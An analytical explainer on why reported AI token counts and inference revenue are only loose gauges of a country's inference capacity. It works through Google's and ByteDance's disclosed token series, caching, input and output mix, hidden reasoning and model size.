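# Reported token volumes and inference revenue as gauges of national inference capacity

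## What do token counts and revenue have to do with serving capacity?

A country's inference capacity is the most work its AI chips could do running trained models, as opposed to training new ones. It limits how many chatbots, coding agents or surveillance systems the country can operate at once, so rival governments want to know it but have trouble measuring it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains why. The US government needs a credible count of China's chips to judge whether its export controls work, but it has no way to look inside the cloud companies that run many of them, and smuggling is hidden by nature. ChinaTalk counted the chips source by source and still warned that its total was probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

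Token counts and revenue are public. Google and ByteDance announce how many tokens their models process, cloud companies report sales, and Chinese officials give a national total. That total was above 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Some readers rank countries directly from such figures, as in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. TechNode was more careful and described the Chinese total as a measure of processing activity. To estimate capacity from activity, an analyst also needs to know how busy the chips were and how many tokens a fully busy chip can process, and companies rarely publish either figure.

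### How tokens become work for chips

A token is the unit of data a model processes. In text it is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and models also break images, audio and video into tokens. Inference takes input tokens (the request and any attached documents) and produces output tokens (the answer). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two stages of this process. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results in the KV cache. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step.

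Prefill is mostly arithmetic, so the chips' computing speed limits it. Decode is limited by memory speed, because at each step the chips must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, out of memory. Output tokens therefore tend to take more chip time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disclosed how its own service ran over 24 hours in February 2025. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), one server of eight Nvidia H800 chips processed about 73,700 input tokens a second during prefill and generated about 14,800 output tokens a second during decode, so an output token took roughly five times as much chip time.

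Some input tokens, called cached tokens, require very little computation. They repeat text that the system has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a long conversation, so the system fetches the stored results instead of computing them again. DeepSeek's total of 608 billion input tokens for that day counts cached tokens the same as other input tokens, and 342 billion of them were cached.

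Chips also differ, so analysts add up a mixed stock by converting each type into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide the chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. The unit measures arithmetic but not memory, which makes it a doubtful guide to inference in particular. ChinaTalk gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. Chinese customers probably bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100e, yet an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving models because its memory is unusually fast.

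### From volume to capacity

Four quantities determine the token volume of a company or country over any period:

$$\text{token volume} = \text{chips} \times \text{hours} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{tokens per chip-hour at full load}$$

Tokens per chip-hour at full load is the number of tokens one chip processes in an hour when it has as much work as it can take. Multiplying this by the number of chips gives capacity. Utilisation is the share of that capacity in use, and the rest is spare. The number of tokens processed per hour therefore equals capacity multiplied by utilisation. This equation holds by definition as long as every term refers to the same chips and the same kind of work, so only the numbers put into it are open to dispute.

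Suppose that a country reports 24 trillion tokens a day and that each of its chips can process 10 million tokens an hour. Either of these invented fleets would produce the report:

| | Small, busy fleet | Large, idle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Utilisation | 80% | 10% |
| Tokens processed per day | 24 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Spare capacity per day | 6 trillion tokens | 216 trillion tokens |

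An outsider who sees only the 24 trillion tokens cannot tell these fleets apart, although one country could take on nine times its present load with its existing chips and the other could add a quarter. At 10 million tokens per chip-hour, the outsider can calculate that the work took at least 100,000 chips. The token count sets no upper limit on the fleet's size, because any number of other chips could have been idle.

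The minimum depends on the assumed rate of 10 million tokens per chip-hour. The country would need at least 500,000 chips if the true rate were 2 million, but only 25,000 if it were 40 million. The rate is uncertain by about this much. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes about 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, while DeepSeek's disclosure works out to nearly 18 million per H800-hour, including cached tokens. A reported volume does show that the country can process that many tokens of that kind. But governments usually care about capacity for another job, with a different model or longer requests, and they need the rate to estimate it.

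Several things move the rate while the hardware stays the same:

- **Request length.** Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips could serve 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 input tokens, and 500 million if each had 128,000. Much of this fortyfold gap comes from counting output alone. With the input tokens included, the totals are about 180 billion and 65 billion.
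- **Speed for each user.** SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a benchmark page from a chip research firm, reports 74 tokens a second per chip when every user must receive 50 tokens a second, against a peak of 1,376 across all the set-ups tested.
- **Software.** A system called Mooncake runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. On hardware of the same scale it takes 75% more requests, according to Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a Chinese financial news item that presents such software as a way to get more out of existing chips while new ones are short.

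### What "utilisation" refers to

Utilisation causes as much trouble as the rate, partly because people use the word for different things. Nick Corvino, who wrote the second part of ChinaTalk's estimate, distinguishes two meanings. He assumes that 55% of the chips deployed for inference are processing requests at a given moment, while the rest are idle overnight, held in reserve for surges in traffic or between requests. He assumes 20% utilisation for all the chips China has ever acquired, since that total also includes chips in transit, clusters that are still starting up and training hardware between runs. He says both numbers are based on conversations and received opinion in the field. He calls the stock of chips he derives before applying the 20% a floor, meaning the fewest chips China could have and still produce the observed workloads.

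A chip can also be active all the time while processing far fewer tokens than it could. During decode, a rack of chips reads the same model weights from memory whether it is answering one user or several hundred, so answering more users at once adds little time, up to a point. By Epoch AI's idealised formulas, a rack of 72 chips serving the open model Kimi K2.6 produces about 109,000 output tokens a second with 100 simultaneous users and about 667,000 with 870. In the 100-user case, a monitor that logs whether chips are active would show them working without a break, even though they were running at about a sixth of their capacity. Utilisation in the identity means tokens processed as a share of tokens possible, which such a monitor doesn't measure.

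Even DeepSeek's unusually open disclosure leaves much about its capacity unknown. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* gives an average of 226.75 servers in use over the day and a peak of 278. These equal 1,814 and 2,224 chips, so a fleet sized for the daily average would have fallen about a fifth short of the peak. The 18 million tokens per chip-hour comes from dividing the day's 776 billion tokens by the hours those chips spent in service. It is therefore the full-load rate multiplied by utilisation, and we cannot calculate either one separately from these figures. The figures also exclude chips that DeepSeek owned but was not using for inference that day.

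For China as a whole, official statistics cover volume, capacity and utilisation separately. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report by the state news agency, gives a daily volume of more than 140 trillion tokens, 2,185 exaflops of "intelligent" computing power at the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), and a 71.4% utilisation rate for the country's computing facilities. These figures can't be combined in the identity because the exaflops cover training as well as inference, and the 71.4% refers to computing facilities in general.

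The growth rates are more informative. Official computing power rose 177% in the year to June 2026, a factor of 2.8. Daily token volume rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to more than 500 trillion in June, a factor of five in half the time. Even if all of the year's new computing power had arrived in those six months, capacity would not have risen fivefold, and something else must have contributed a further factor of 1.8 to token growth. Utilisation or the rate per chip may have risen, more of the stock may have moved to inference, Chinese firms may have run more of the load on chips abroad, or the count may have become broader.

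### From revenue to tokens

Revenue is one step further from the chips:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{billed tokens} \times \text{average price per token}$$

If DeepSeek had billed all 776 billion tokens at the list prices of its R1 model, for example, it would have earned $562,027 that day, or about 72 cents per million tokens. That figure is an average of three list prices per million tokens (14 cents for cached input, 55 cents for other input, and a higher price for output), weighted by how many tokens of each kind DeepSeek served.

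The average price per token can change even when list prices don't. ByteDance's model Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens for input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). A customer who sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000 pays an average of 8.7 yuan per million. If nine-tenths of the input is cached, the average drops to 4.8 yuan. An analyst who divided revenue by the old average would conclude that the customer's volume had fallen by almost half, even though it had not changed.

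Revenue also reflects only billed tokens. More than 200 million people a day use ByteDance's Doubao app, which brought in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, according to iFeng Tech's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That use occupies chips but adds almost nothing to revenue. Revenue can therefore support a minimum estimate of capacity, as token volume can, but a weaker one. The analyst has to estimate the average price to convert revenue into billed tokens, and then still needs the token rate per chip.

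### Who treats tokens as an indicator

The most open advocate is China's National Data Administration, which runs data policy. Its head, Liu Liehong, called token usage a key indicator of the AI industry's capacity to create value, CnTechPost reported in *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026), an article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, reports that in March 2026 he also gave tokens an official Chinese name and described them as "settlement units" that people can measure, price and trade. At the briefing on the first quarter of 2026, an official of the National Bureau of Statistics of China cited daily token volume alongside the growth of chip manufacturing. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, has called token usage a key indicator of the speed of AI development,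 TechNode reported.

These claims are reasonable enough as descriptions of activity, adoption and growth. Neither Liu nor Tan offered the figure as a measure of what China's chips could do. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* comes closer to that when it calls token consumption a key indicator of demand for AI infrastructure, but demand can exceed capacity or fall well below it.

Even the narrower claims have sceptics. Sun (2026), of the research firm Gartner, argued in *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标* that token consumption is a misleading sign of market leadership because it does not reflect business value or efficiency. Liu Weiguang, a senior vice president of Alibaba Cloud, objected to treating all tokens as the same in an interview for Liu, Zheng and colleagues' *Tokens Are Becoming New Standard to Measure Tech Firm’s Competitiveness*. Alibaba publishes little token data, so he may have had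 a motive to play the measure down. He was talking about commercial value, but the objection is at least as strong for chip time, because a cached token takes much less of it than an output token. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also point to banks and carmakers that run models on their own hardware, where no cloud company counts the tokens. If that use is large, the minimum an analyst derives from public cloud volumes is too low.

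## What have Google, ByteDance and others disclosed?

Google and ByteDance publish the longest-running series of token figures, both starting in May 2024. Google's all-surfaces total covers its own products and outside customers, while a second series covers only use through its APIs, the paid interfaces through which developers send requests to a model. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announces most of Google's figures. ByteDance's Volcano Engine publishes a daily average for the Doubao models.

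Google reports tokens per month in one series and per minute in the other, while ByteDance reports tokens per day. The table converts everything to tokens per day, dividing monthly figures by 30.4 and multiplying per-minute figures by 1,440. Most of the original figures are round numbers qualified by "over", "roughly" or "nearly", so the conversions are approximate too. Google's dates are announcement dates, except in the first row, which Google published a year late. Doubao's dates are the months that the figures describe.

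| Date | As announced | Tokens per day | Speaker and occasion | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, all surfaces** | | | | |
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 trillion | Pichai, I/O conference, May 2025 | Products and APIs |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 16 trillion | Pichai, I/O conference | Products and APIs |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 32 trillion | Google, Q2 earnings call | Surfaces |
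| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 trillion | Pichai, Google Cloud event and Q3 earnings call | All surfaces |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 105 trillion | Pichai, I/O conference | Surfaces |
| **Google, API use** | | | | |
| October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 trillion | Pichai, Q3 earnings call | Customers' direct API use |
| February 2026 | 10 billion a minute | 14 trillion | Pichai, Q4 earnings call | Customers' direct API use |
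| April 2026 | 16 billion a minute | 23 trillion | Pichai, Q1 earnings call | Customers' direct API use |
| May 2026 | 19 billion a minute | 27 trillion | Pichai, I/O conference | Model APIs |
| July 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 32 trillion | Pichai, Q2 earnings call | Model APIs |
| October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 trillion | Alphabet, Q3 results | First-party model APIs |
| **ByteDance, Doubao** | | | | |
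| May 2024 | 120 billion a day | 0.12 trillion | Volcano Engine, baseline at launch | Doubao models |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion a day | 12.7 trillion | Volcano Engine | Doubao models |
| May 2025 | 16.4 trillion a day | 16.4 trillion | Volcano Engine | Doubao models |
| September 2025 | 30 trillion a day | 30 trillion | Volcano Engine | Doubao models |
| December 2025 | 50 trillion a day | 50 trillion | Volcano Engine | Doubao models |
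| March 2026 | 120 trillion a day | 120 trillion | Volcano Engine, with the public beta of a video model | Doubao models |
| June 2026 | 180 trillion a day | 180 trillion | Tan Dai, FORCE conference | Doubao models |

### Google's all-surfaces total

Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, reported more than 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. Google chose that starting point when it already knew how steep the growth had been. Google (2025) reported more than 980 trillion on its second-quarter earnings call that July. It announced the next figure, 1.3 quadrillion, at a Google Cloud event, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, and Pichai repeated it on the October earnings call. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, gave the most recent total, more than 3.2 quadrillion a month, which is about 330 times the volume of two years before.

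The growth was uneven. The total doubled in the two months to July 2025, rose by only a third over the next three, and then grew about two and a half times in the seven months to May 2026. Extending the early-summer pace from July 2025 would have produced a forecast of about 31 quadrillion tokens a month for May 2026, roughly ten times what Google reported. The dates are also imprecise. The Decoder places the 980 trillion in June, while Pichai refers to a July announcement, and a month's difference changes the growth rate a great deal over such a short interval.

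On the October 2025 call, Pichai (2025) described 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month as more than twentyfold growth in a year, which implies a monthly total of no more than about 65 trillion in autumn 2024. The total then rose at least sevenfold in seven months, to 480 trillion in May 2025, much faster than any growth Google has reported since October 2025.

More users account for only part of the later growth. Between the two I/O conferences, monthly users of Google's chatbot app, Gemini, rose from 400 million to more than 900 million, while daily requests to it grew more than sevenfold. Google's token total across all its surfaces also grew nearly sevenfold. The app is only one of those surfaces, so the match may be a coincidence, but a projection of tokens based on user numbers would have been far too low.

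Google does not seem to have updated its total token count since May 2026. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that July, Pichai (2026) gave only the API figure. The October results included a new API figure and a new count of app users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists only those two in its table of Alphabet's AI usage figures. The best available figure for Google's total was therefore more than six months old by December.

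### Google's API series

The API series is more regular, with a new figure on every earnings call since October 2025. It grew about 4.6-fold in a year, from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion.

Pichai has twice given API and all-surfaces figures on the same occasion. In October 2025, API use was about 10 trillion tokens a day out of 43 trillion, or 24%. In May 2026, it was 27 trillion out of 105 trillion, or 26%. These percentages assume that the all-surfaces total includes API use. It evidently does, because Pichai described the 9.7 trillion and 480 trillion as totals "across our products and APIs" in 2025 and gave the same two numbers as totals "across our surfaces" in 2026. About three-quarters of the tokens that Google reports therefore come from outside the API.

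The share also allows a rough update of the total. If API use still made up 24% to 26% of the whole in October 2026, Google was processing about 175 to 195 trillion tokens a day, or 5.4 to 5.9 quadrillion a month. That is a guess based on two observations, and it would be too high if developers' use had grown faster than use of Search and the Gemini app in the meantime.

Part of the remainder comes from Google's own use. Pichai said in May 2026 that the company's internal AI tools for developers were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. If Google includes these tokens in the all-surfaces total, they made up about 3% of it, but their volume was doubling every few weeks.

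The API figures are rates at about the time of each earnings call, not quarterly averages. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai said Google's models "now process" over 10 billion tokens a minute, and in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) used the same words for more than 16 billion. The 19 billion he gave three weeks after the second call falls between the April and July figures, as expected if these are current rates.

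Rijo reports that Alphabet put its API growth between July and October 2026 at 40%, but going from 22 billion to 32 billion is a rise of 45%. Rounding could explain the difference. The published figures show that volume more than quadrupled in a year, but they are too coarse to show whether growth sped up or slowed down by a few points from one quarter to the next.

Google has also changed how it describes the series. Until April 2026 Pichai spoke of "direct API use by our customers". In May and July he said "our model APIs", which might also include Google products that call the same interfaces. But he compared July's 22 billion directly with April's 16 billion, so he evidently regards them as one series. The growth is also smooth enough that a large change of scope looks unlikely.

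### ByteDance's Doubao

Doubao processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and more than 180 trillion in June 2026, a 1,500-fold increase, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026). The increase is so large partly because ByteDance measures from the month it launched the model, when hardly anyone could have been using it. A fairer measure is the growth from May 2025 to June 2026, when Doubao's volume rose elevenfold, compared with a nearly sevenfold rise in Google's all-surfaces total over about the same period.

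At the June conference, Tan Dai of Volcano Engine saw no sign of the growth slowing, Securities Times reported. Whether that is true depends on how one measures growth. Doubao's volume doubled in the three months to March 2026, by TechNode's account, and then rose by half in the three months to June. Each period added around 60 trillion tokens a day. The absolute increase held steady, in other words, while the percentage growth fell by half. (The doubling implies about 60 trillion a day at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 50 trillion that Volcano Engine gave for December, so the first increase may have been nearer 70 trillion.)

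Volcano Engine appears to have published no figure newer than June's, so analysts have to project the rest of 2026. If Doubao's daily volume rises by another 60 trillion tokens each quarter, it will reach 300 trillion in December. It would reach 405 trillion if it grew 50% a quarter, and 720 trillion if it went back to doubling every quarter. One quarter of slower growth is little evidence for choosing among these projections, though a return to doubling would require growth to accelerate sharply.

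In May 2025 Google and Doubao were almost level, at 15.8 and 16.4 trillion tokens a day. Google led that autumn, by 43 trillion to 30 trillion, and by mid-2026 Doubao led by 180 trillion to 105 trillion. These comparisons are meaningful only to the extent that the two companies count the same things. Tan attributed Doubao's growth in early 2026 mainly to AI video creation and to agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The 120 trillion figure came out as Volcano Engine opened its video model, Seedance 2.0, to business customers for testing.

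ByteDance does not regularly publish a counterpart to Google's API series. The closest available figure comes from Securities Times, which reported that customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025 and that Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of them, or about 2.6 trillion a day on average. Doubao's total volume rose from 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 to 50 trillion by December. If the two figures count tokens in the same way, public-cloud customers probably accounted for less than a fifth of Doubao's volume in 2025. Most of ByteDance's reported tokens, like most of Google's, therefore seem to come from outside the part of the business that sells them.

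### OpenAI, Microsoft and the companies that publish little

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's developer conference in October 2025 that its API was processing more than 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. That was slightly below Google's 7 billion a minute in the same month. OpenAI's figure excludes ChatGPT, its main consumer product. If the API made up the same share of OpenAI's tokens as it did of Google's, OpenAI's total volume would have been about four times as large, but there is no particular reason to think the shares were the same.

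Microsoft's figures are harder to compare over time because they cover different periods. Chief executive Satya Nadella said in April 2025 that Microsoft had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in the previous quarter, including 50 trillion in March alone. Three months later he reported 500 trillion for the fiscal year, this time for Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. That is about 1.6 trillion tokens a day in March and an average of about 1.4 trillion a day over the fiscal year. These figures, like Altman's, are too old to compare with Google's or ByteDance's for 2026.

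Baidu, the Chinese search company, has reported API calls instead of tokens, with about 1.65 billion calls a day in December 2024. A call may involve a few dozen tokens or several hundred thousand, so converting this figure into a token volume requires guessing the average number of tokens per call. Alibaba releases little data, and Amazon, Tencent and Anthropic appear to publish no regular series.

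Google's token counts appear to leave out Anthropic's use of Google's chips, which is a serious omission for anyone gauging American capacity. Pichai said in October 2025 that Anthropic planned to use up to 1 million of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google's API series covers its "first-party" models, such as Gemini, and Pichai has described the all-surfaces total as tokens that "our models" process. Whatever Anthropic runs on those TPUs would therefore be missing from both counts, so dividing Google's reported tokens by all of its chips would make the fleet look less busy than it is.

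### When companies release figures, and in what units

Companies don't have to publish their token volumes, and no auditor checks the figures. Companies announce them in speeches and slides, usually while promoting a product. Tan announced the 180 trillion figure at the event where Volcano Engine launched Doubao 2.1 Pro. In his I/O speech in May 2026, Pichai said that leading companies were processing about 1 trillion tokens a day. He said they could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work from other frontier models to the new Gemini 3.5 Flash. He called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption. He also said on stage that some people might call this "token maxing" and that there was "probably some truth to that", but this remark is not in the transcript that Google published.

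The Decoder objected that the figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens mostly reflected computing effort and was a poor measure of real usage or practical value. That is a fair criticism of a headline number meant to impress customers and investors. It matters less to someone estimating capacity, who wants to measure computing effort.

Because disclosure is voluntary, a missing number is hard to interpret. Pichai left the all-surfaces total out of his remarks on the February and April 2026 earnings calls, yet it had more than doubled by the time he next gave it, in May. Its absence since then is no better evidence of a slowdown. But Google could also stop reporting the total for good if growth did stall, and for the first few quarters outsiders couldn't tell this from a temporary omission. Alphabet is selective about other figures too. Rijo notes that its October 2026 earnings documents give no figures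 for the Gemini app's daily use or revenue.

Companies also change units, most visibly when they count large customers. Google's successive announcements ran as follows:

- October 2025: nearly 150 cloud customers had each processed about 1 trillion tokens over the past 12 months.
- February 2026: nearly 350 had each processed more than 100 billion in December alone.
- April 2026: 330 had each passed 1 trillion over 12 months, and 35 of them had passed 10 trillion.
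- May 2026: more than 375 had passed 1 trillion over 12 months.
- July 2026: nearly 500 had passed 1 trillion, and more than 2,000 enterprises had passed 100 billion.

The reported figure fell from 350 to 330 in the spring of 2026 only because the measure changed. The February figure used a lower threshold and a shorter period, so a customer could meet the threshold with one busy month.

Such counts are also a poor measure of total volume. The April announcement implies at least 645 trillion tokens over the year (35 customers at 10 trillion and 295 at 1 trillion), or about 1.8 trillion a day. API use had reached 10 trillion a day halfway through that year and 23 trillion by the end.

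Volcano Engine's count of customers above 1 trillion tokens has a similar problem. It rose from 100 companies at the end of 2025 to 140 in March 2026 and more than 200 in June. TechNode describes the March figure as companies whose cumulative use had passed 1 trillion tokens, while Securities Times describes the June figure as companies using over 1 trillion a year. Both use the same baseline of 100. Unlike an annual count, a cumulative count can't fall when customers leave.

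Google's newest disclosure uses a different measure, the total for one model since its launch. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that the model, launched on 18 November 2026, had processed 100 trillion tokens through the API by 4 December. That averages about 6 trillion a day, or roughly 14% of the API volume that Alphabet reported in October. Use of a new model usually climbs after launch, so the daily rate by early December was probably higher than the average. The total can't be used to extend the API series, though, because some of the tokens may have come from customers who switched from older Gemini models and whose usage would have been in the API count anyway.

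## What is counted when a company reports tokens?

Google's and ByteDance's totals add up tokens that take very different amounts of chip time. A token read from a cache counts the same as one that a large model generates. An estimate of the number of chips needed to process a total will be too high if the reported tokens took less chip time than the tokens on which the assumed processing rate is based, and too low if they took more.

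Weighting tokens by price gives a rough sense of how large these errors can get. Doubao 2.1 Pro's list prices per million tokens are 6 yuan for uncached input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output. If processing an uncached input token is one unit of work, these prices imply 0.2 units for a cached token and 5 for an output token. The weights are only approximate because prices include profit margins. The output weight is typical, though, since *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), a study of AI agents that call outside tools, reports output prices of four to eight times input prices.

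### Input and output

Most tokens are input. The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic up to November 2025, reports that the average request grew from about 1,500 input tokens to more than 6,000, while average output grew from about 150 tokens to 400. Epoch AI cites the same study but gives averages of 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. The study also gives an average of just over 5,400 tokens for input and output together, which isn't fully consistent with its separate figures. There are probably between 7 and 15 input tokens for every output token.

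Coding agents send much more input. Programming requests on OpenRouter routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens, and Epoch AI assumes that a typical request from a coding agent has 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), whose data run to October 2026, still puts programming at half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so its ratios are a poor guide to Google Search or the Doubao app, where people often type short questions.

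An analyst who mistakes a combined total of input and output tokens for output alone will overstate the work by a factor of 3.4 for a request with 6,000 tokens in and 800 out, and by 4.3 for the coding request. Mistaking output alone for the combined total causes a larger error, an underestimate by a factor of 8.5 for the first request and 26 for the second. Epoch AI considers it very likely that Google's total includes both input and output. If Google processed eight input tokens for each output token, its 1.2 billion tokens a second in May 2026 would have included about 130 million output tokens a second.

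The exact ratio of input to output tokens matters much less if a total is known to include both. The general request takes about 1.5 units of work per token and the coding request 1.15. This difference may be misleading, because each token takes more computation in a long request, where the model has to relate it to all the tokens before it. But Epoch AI estimates that the same chips process only about 13% fewer input and output tokens per second when requests grow from 8,000 input tokens to 25,000. The rate drops sharply only when requests are much longer than that.

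### Cached input

More than half of the input tokens in DeepSeek's one-day disclosure were cached. The share should be higher for agents, which resend their growing history to the model at every step, but measurements are hard to find. Epoch AI assumes 80% in one of its calculations.

A price that ByteDance advertised gives a better clue. According to iTiger's *Doubao AI Model 2.1 Launches with Over 10x Token Usage Growth*, Doubao 2.1 Pro costs an average of 1.96 yuan per million tokens in coding and agent work. Suppose that such work involves *r* input tokens for each output token and that a share *c* of the input is cached. At list prices, the average is then

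$$\text{average price} = \frac{r\,(6 - 4.8c) + 30}{r + 1}$$

Output raises this average, so the average can reach 1.96 yuan only if 6 − 4.8*c* is below 1.96. At least 84% of the input must therefore be cached, whatever the ratio of input to output. A request with 128,000 tokens in and 1,000 out reaches 1.96 yuan when 89% of its input is cached. A request with 25,000 in and 1,000 out can't reach that price, because it would average 2.31 yuan even if all its input were cached. The advertised price therefore suggests requests that are both very long and heavily cached. However, ByteDance had an incentive to advertise a workload that made its price look low, and an unlisted discount would reduce the caching required.

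The table applies the weights to several kinds of request. The last row is invented, to show the other extreme.

| Request | Input tokens | Share cached | Output tokens | Units of work | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter average, as cited by Epoch AI | 6,000 | 0% | 800 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| OpenRouter average, from *State of AI* | 6,000 | 0% | 400 | 8,000 | 1.25 |
| Coding agent | 25,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 30,000 | 1.15 |
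| Coding agent with caching | 25,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 14,000 | 0.54 |
| Short question, long reasoning | 500 | 0% | 2,000 | 10,500 | 4.2 |

Treating cached tokens as ordinary input overstates the coding agent's work by a factor of about two and the 128,000-token request's work by a factor of about three. The error mostly disappears if the processing rate comes from a service with a similar share of cached input. DeepSeek's rate, for example, already includes cached tokens, so it suits a company with moderate caching but would still overstate the number of chips needed by a company that mostly serves agents.

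### Hidden reasoning

Many models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. Chips have to generate these reasoning tokens like any other output. *State of AI* counts them as output and finds that models built for reasoning handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor.

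Google and ByteDance don't appear to say whether their totals include hidden reasoning. The totals probably do, since developers generally bill for it as output. If a total left it out, the estimate would be too low by an amount that depends on the request. According to datayuan, in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, ByteDance reported in October 2025 that a new low-reasoning setting for Doubao 1.6 cut total output tokens by 77.5% with no loss in quality. If a count omitted 77.5% of output, it would understate the work of a request with 6,000 tokens in and 800 out by about 30%. For the short question with long reasoning, it would be too low by a factor of nearly four.

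The average effect at ByteDance was probably smaller at the time, because business customers turned reasoning on for only 18% of their use. Low-reasoning settings also make the totals harder to compare over time, because they let a company answer the same questions with far fewer tokens. Its reported volume could therefore fall while its service grew.

### Small and large models

Model size could produce the largest error. Most of the arithmetic for a token is proportional to the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for that token. Epoch AI counts two operations per active parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the request. Its reference model, Kimi K2.6, activates 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters. A model that activates 3 billion needs about a tenth as much of this arithmetic per token. An analyst who benchmarked the large model when most of the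 traffic went to the small one would overestimate the number of chips roughly tenfold.

Small models may well process many of Google's tokens, since Epoch AI thinks many of them go toward writing short summaries of search results. Epoch AI calls it lavish to assume that a trillion-parameter model handles every Google request. On OpenRouter, small open models (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters) were losing share to larger ones in 2025, but people often run small models on their own hardware, where OpenRouter can't count the tokens.

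The error can also go the other way. Frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may well be larger than the open models that outsiders can benchmark. The price per output token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half its price as gross margin, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells close to cost. Even with those margins, GPT-5.5 would be nearly four times as expensive to run. A Chinese and an American company with the same token counts could therefore need very different numbers of chips.

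### Different tokenizers

Each model has a tokenizer, a component that divides text into tokens by its own rules. *统计 Gemini 模型的词元数和计费字符数*, a guide for app developers from Google's Firebase, puts a Gemini token at about four characters and 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. Other models may split the same sentence into more or fewer tokens.

*BRQGen* (2026), a paper about a system that checks software bug reports for missing information, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The system was run with several models on the same 856 reports. On reports that needed no follow-up, each model made almost exactly one call per report, and average input ranged from 4,832 to 5,119 tokens, a gap of about 6%. Small differences in the number of calls may explain part of the gap. It could be wider for Chinese text, or between models from different years.

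Differences between tokenizers distort comparisons of how much text two countries process more than they distort estimates of chip capacity, because a model does about the same work per token whether the token stands for three characters or five. They would seriously bias a capacity estimate only if the analyst started from words or documents and converted them into tokens.

### Own products and paying customers

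Customers' API use accounts for only about a quarter of Google's total tokens, so an estimate based on API tokens alone would be about four times too low. For ByteDance, such an estimate could be five or more times too low, judging by its sales on public clouds in 2025.

Multiplying API use by four corrects the token count but not the mix of tokens. Developers send long prompts, often with code or documents, while someone using Search may trigger a single short summary. A company also has a strong reason to run free products on its smallest adequate model, since users don't pay for the extra chip time a larger one needs. Tokens in consumer products probably take less computation on average than API tokens, though heavily cached coding traffic may be an exception.

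### Images, audio and video

Google and ByteDance also do not break down their totals by type of data. The Decoder says Google's total probably includes images, audio and video. Firebase's guide says that Gemini's token counts reflect the size of any files in the input, but that the counting tool does not work with Imagen, a Google model that generates images. Some media use may therefore be missing from Google's total.

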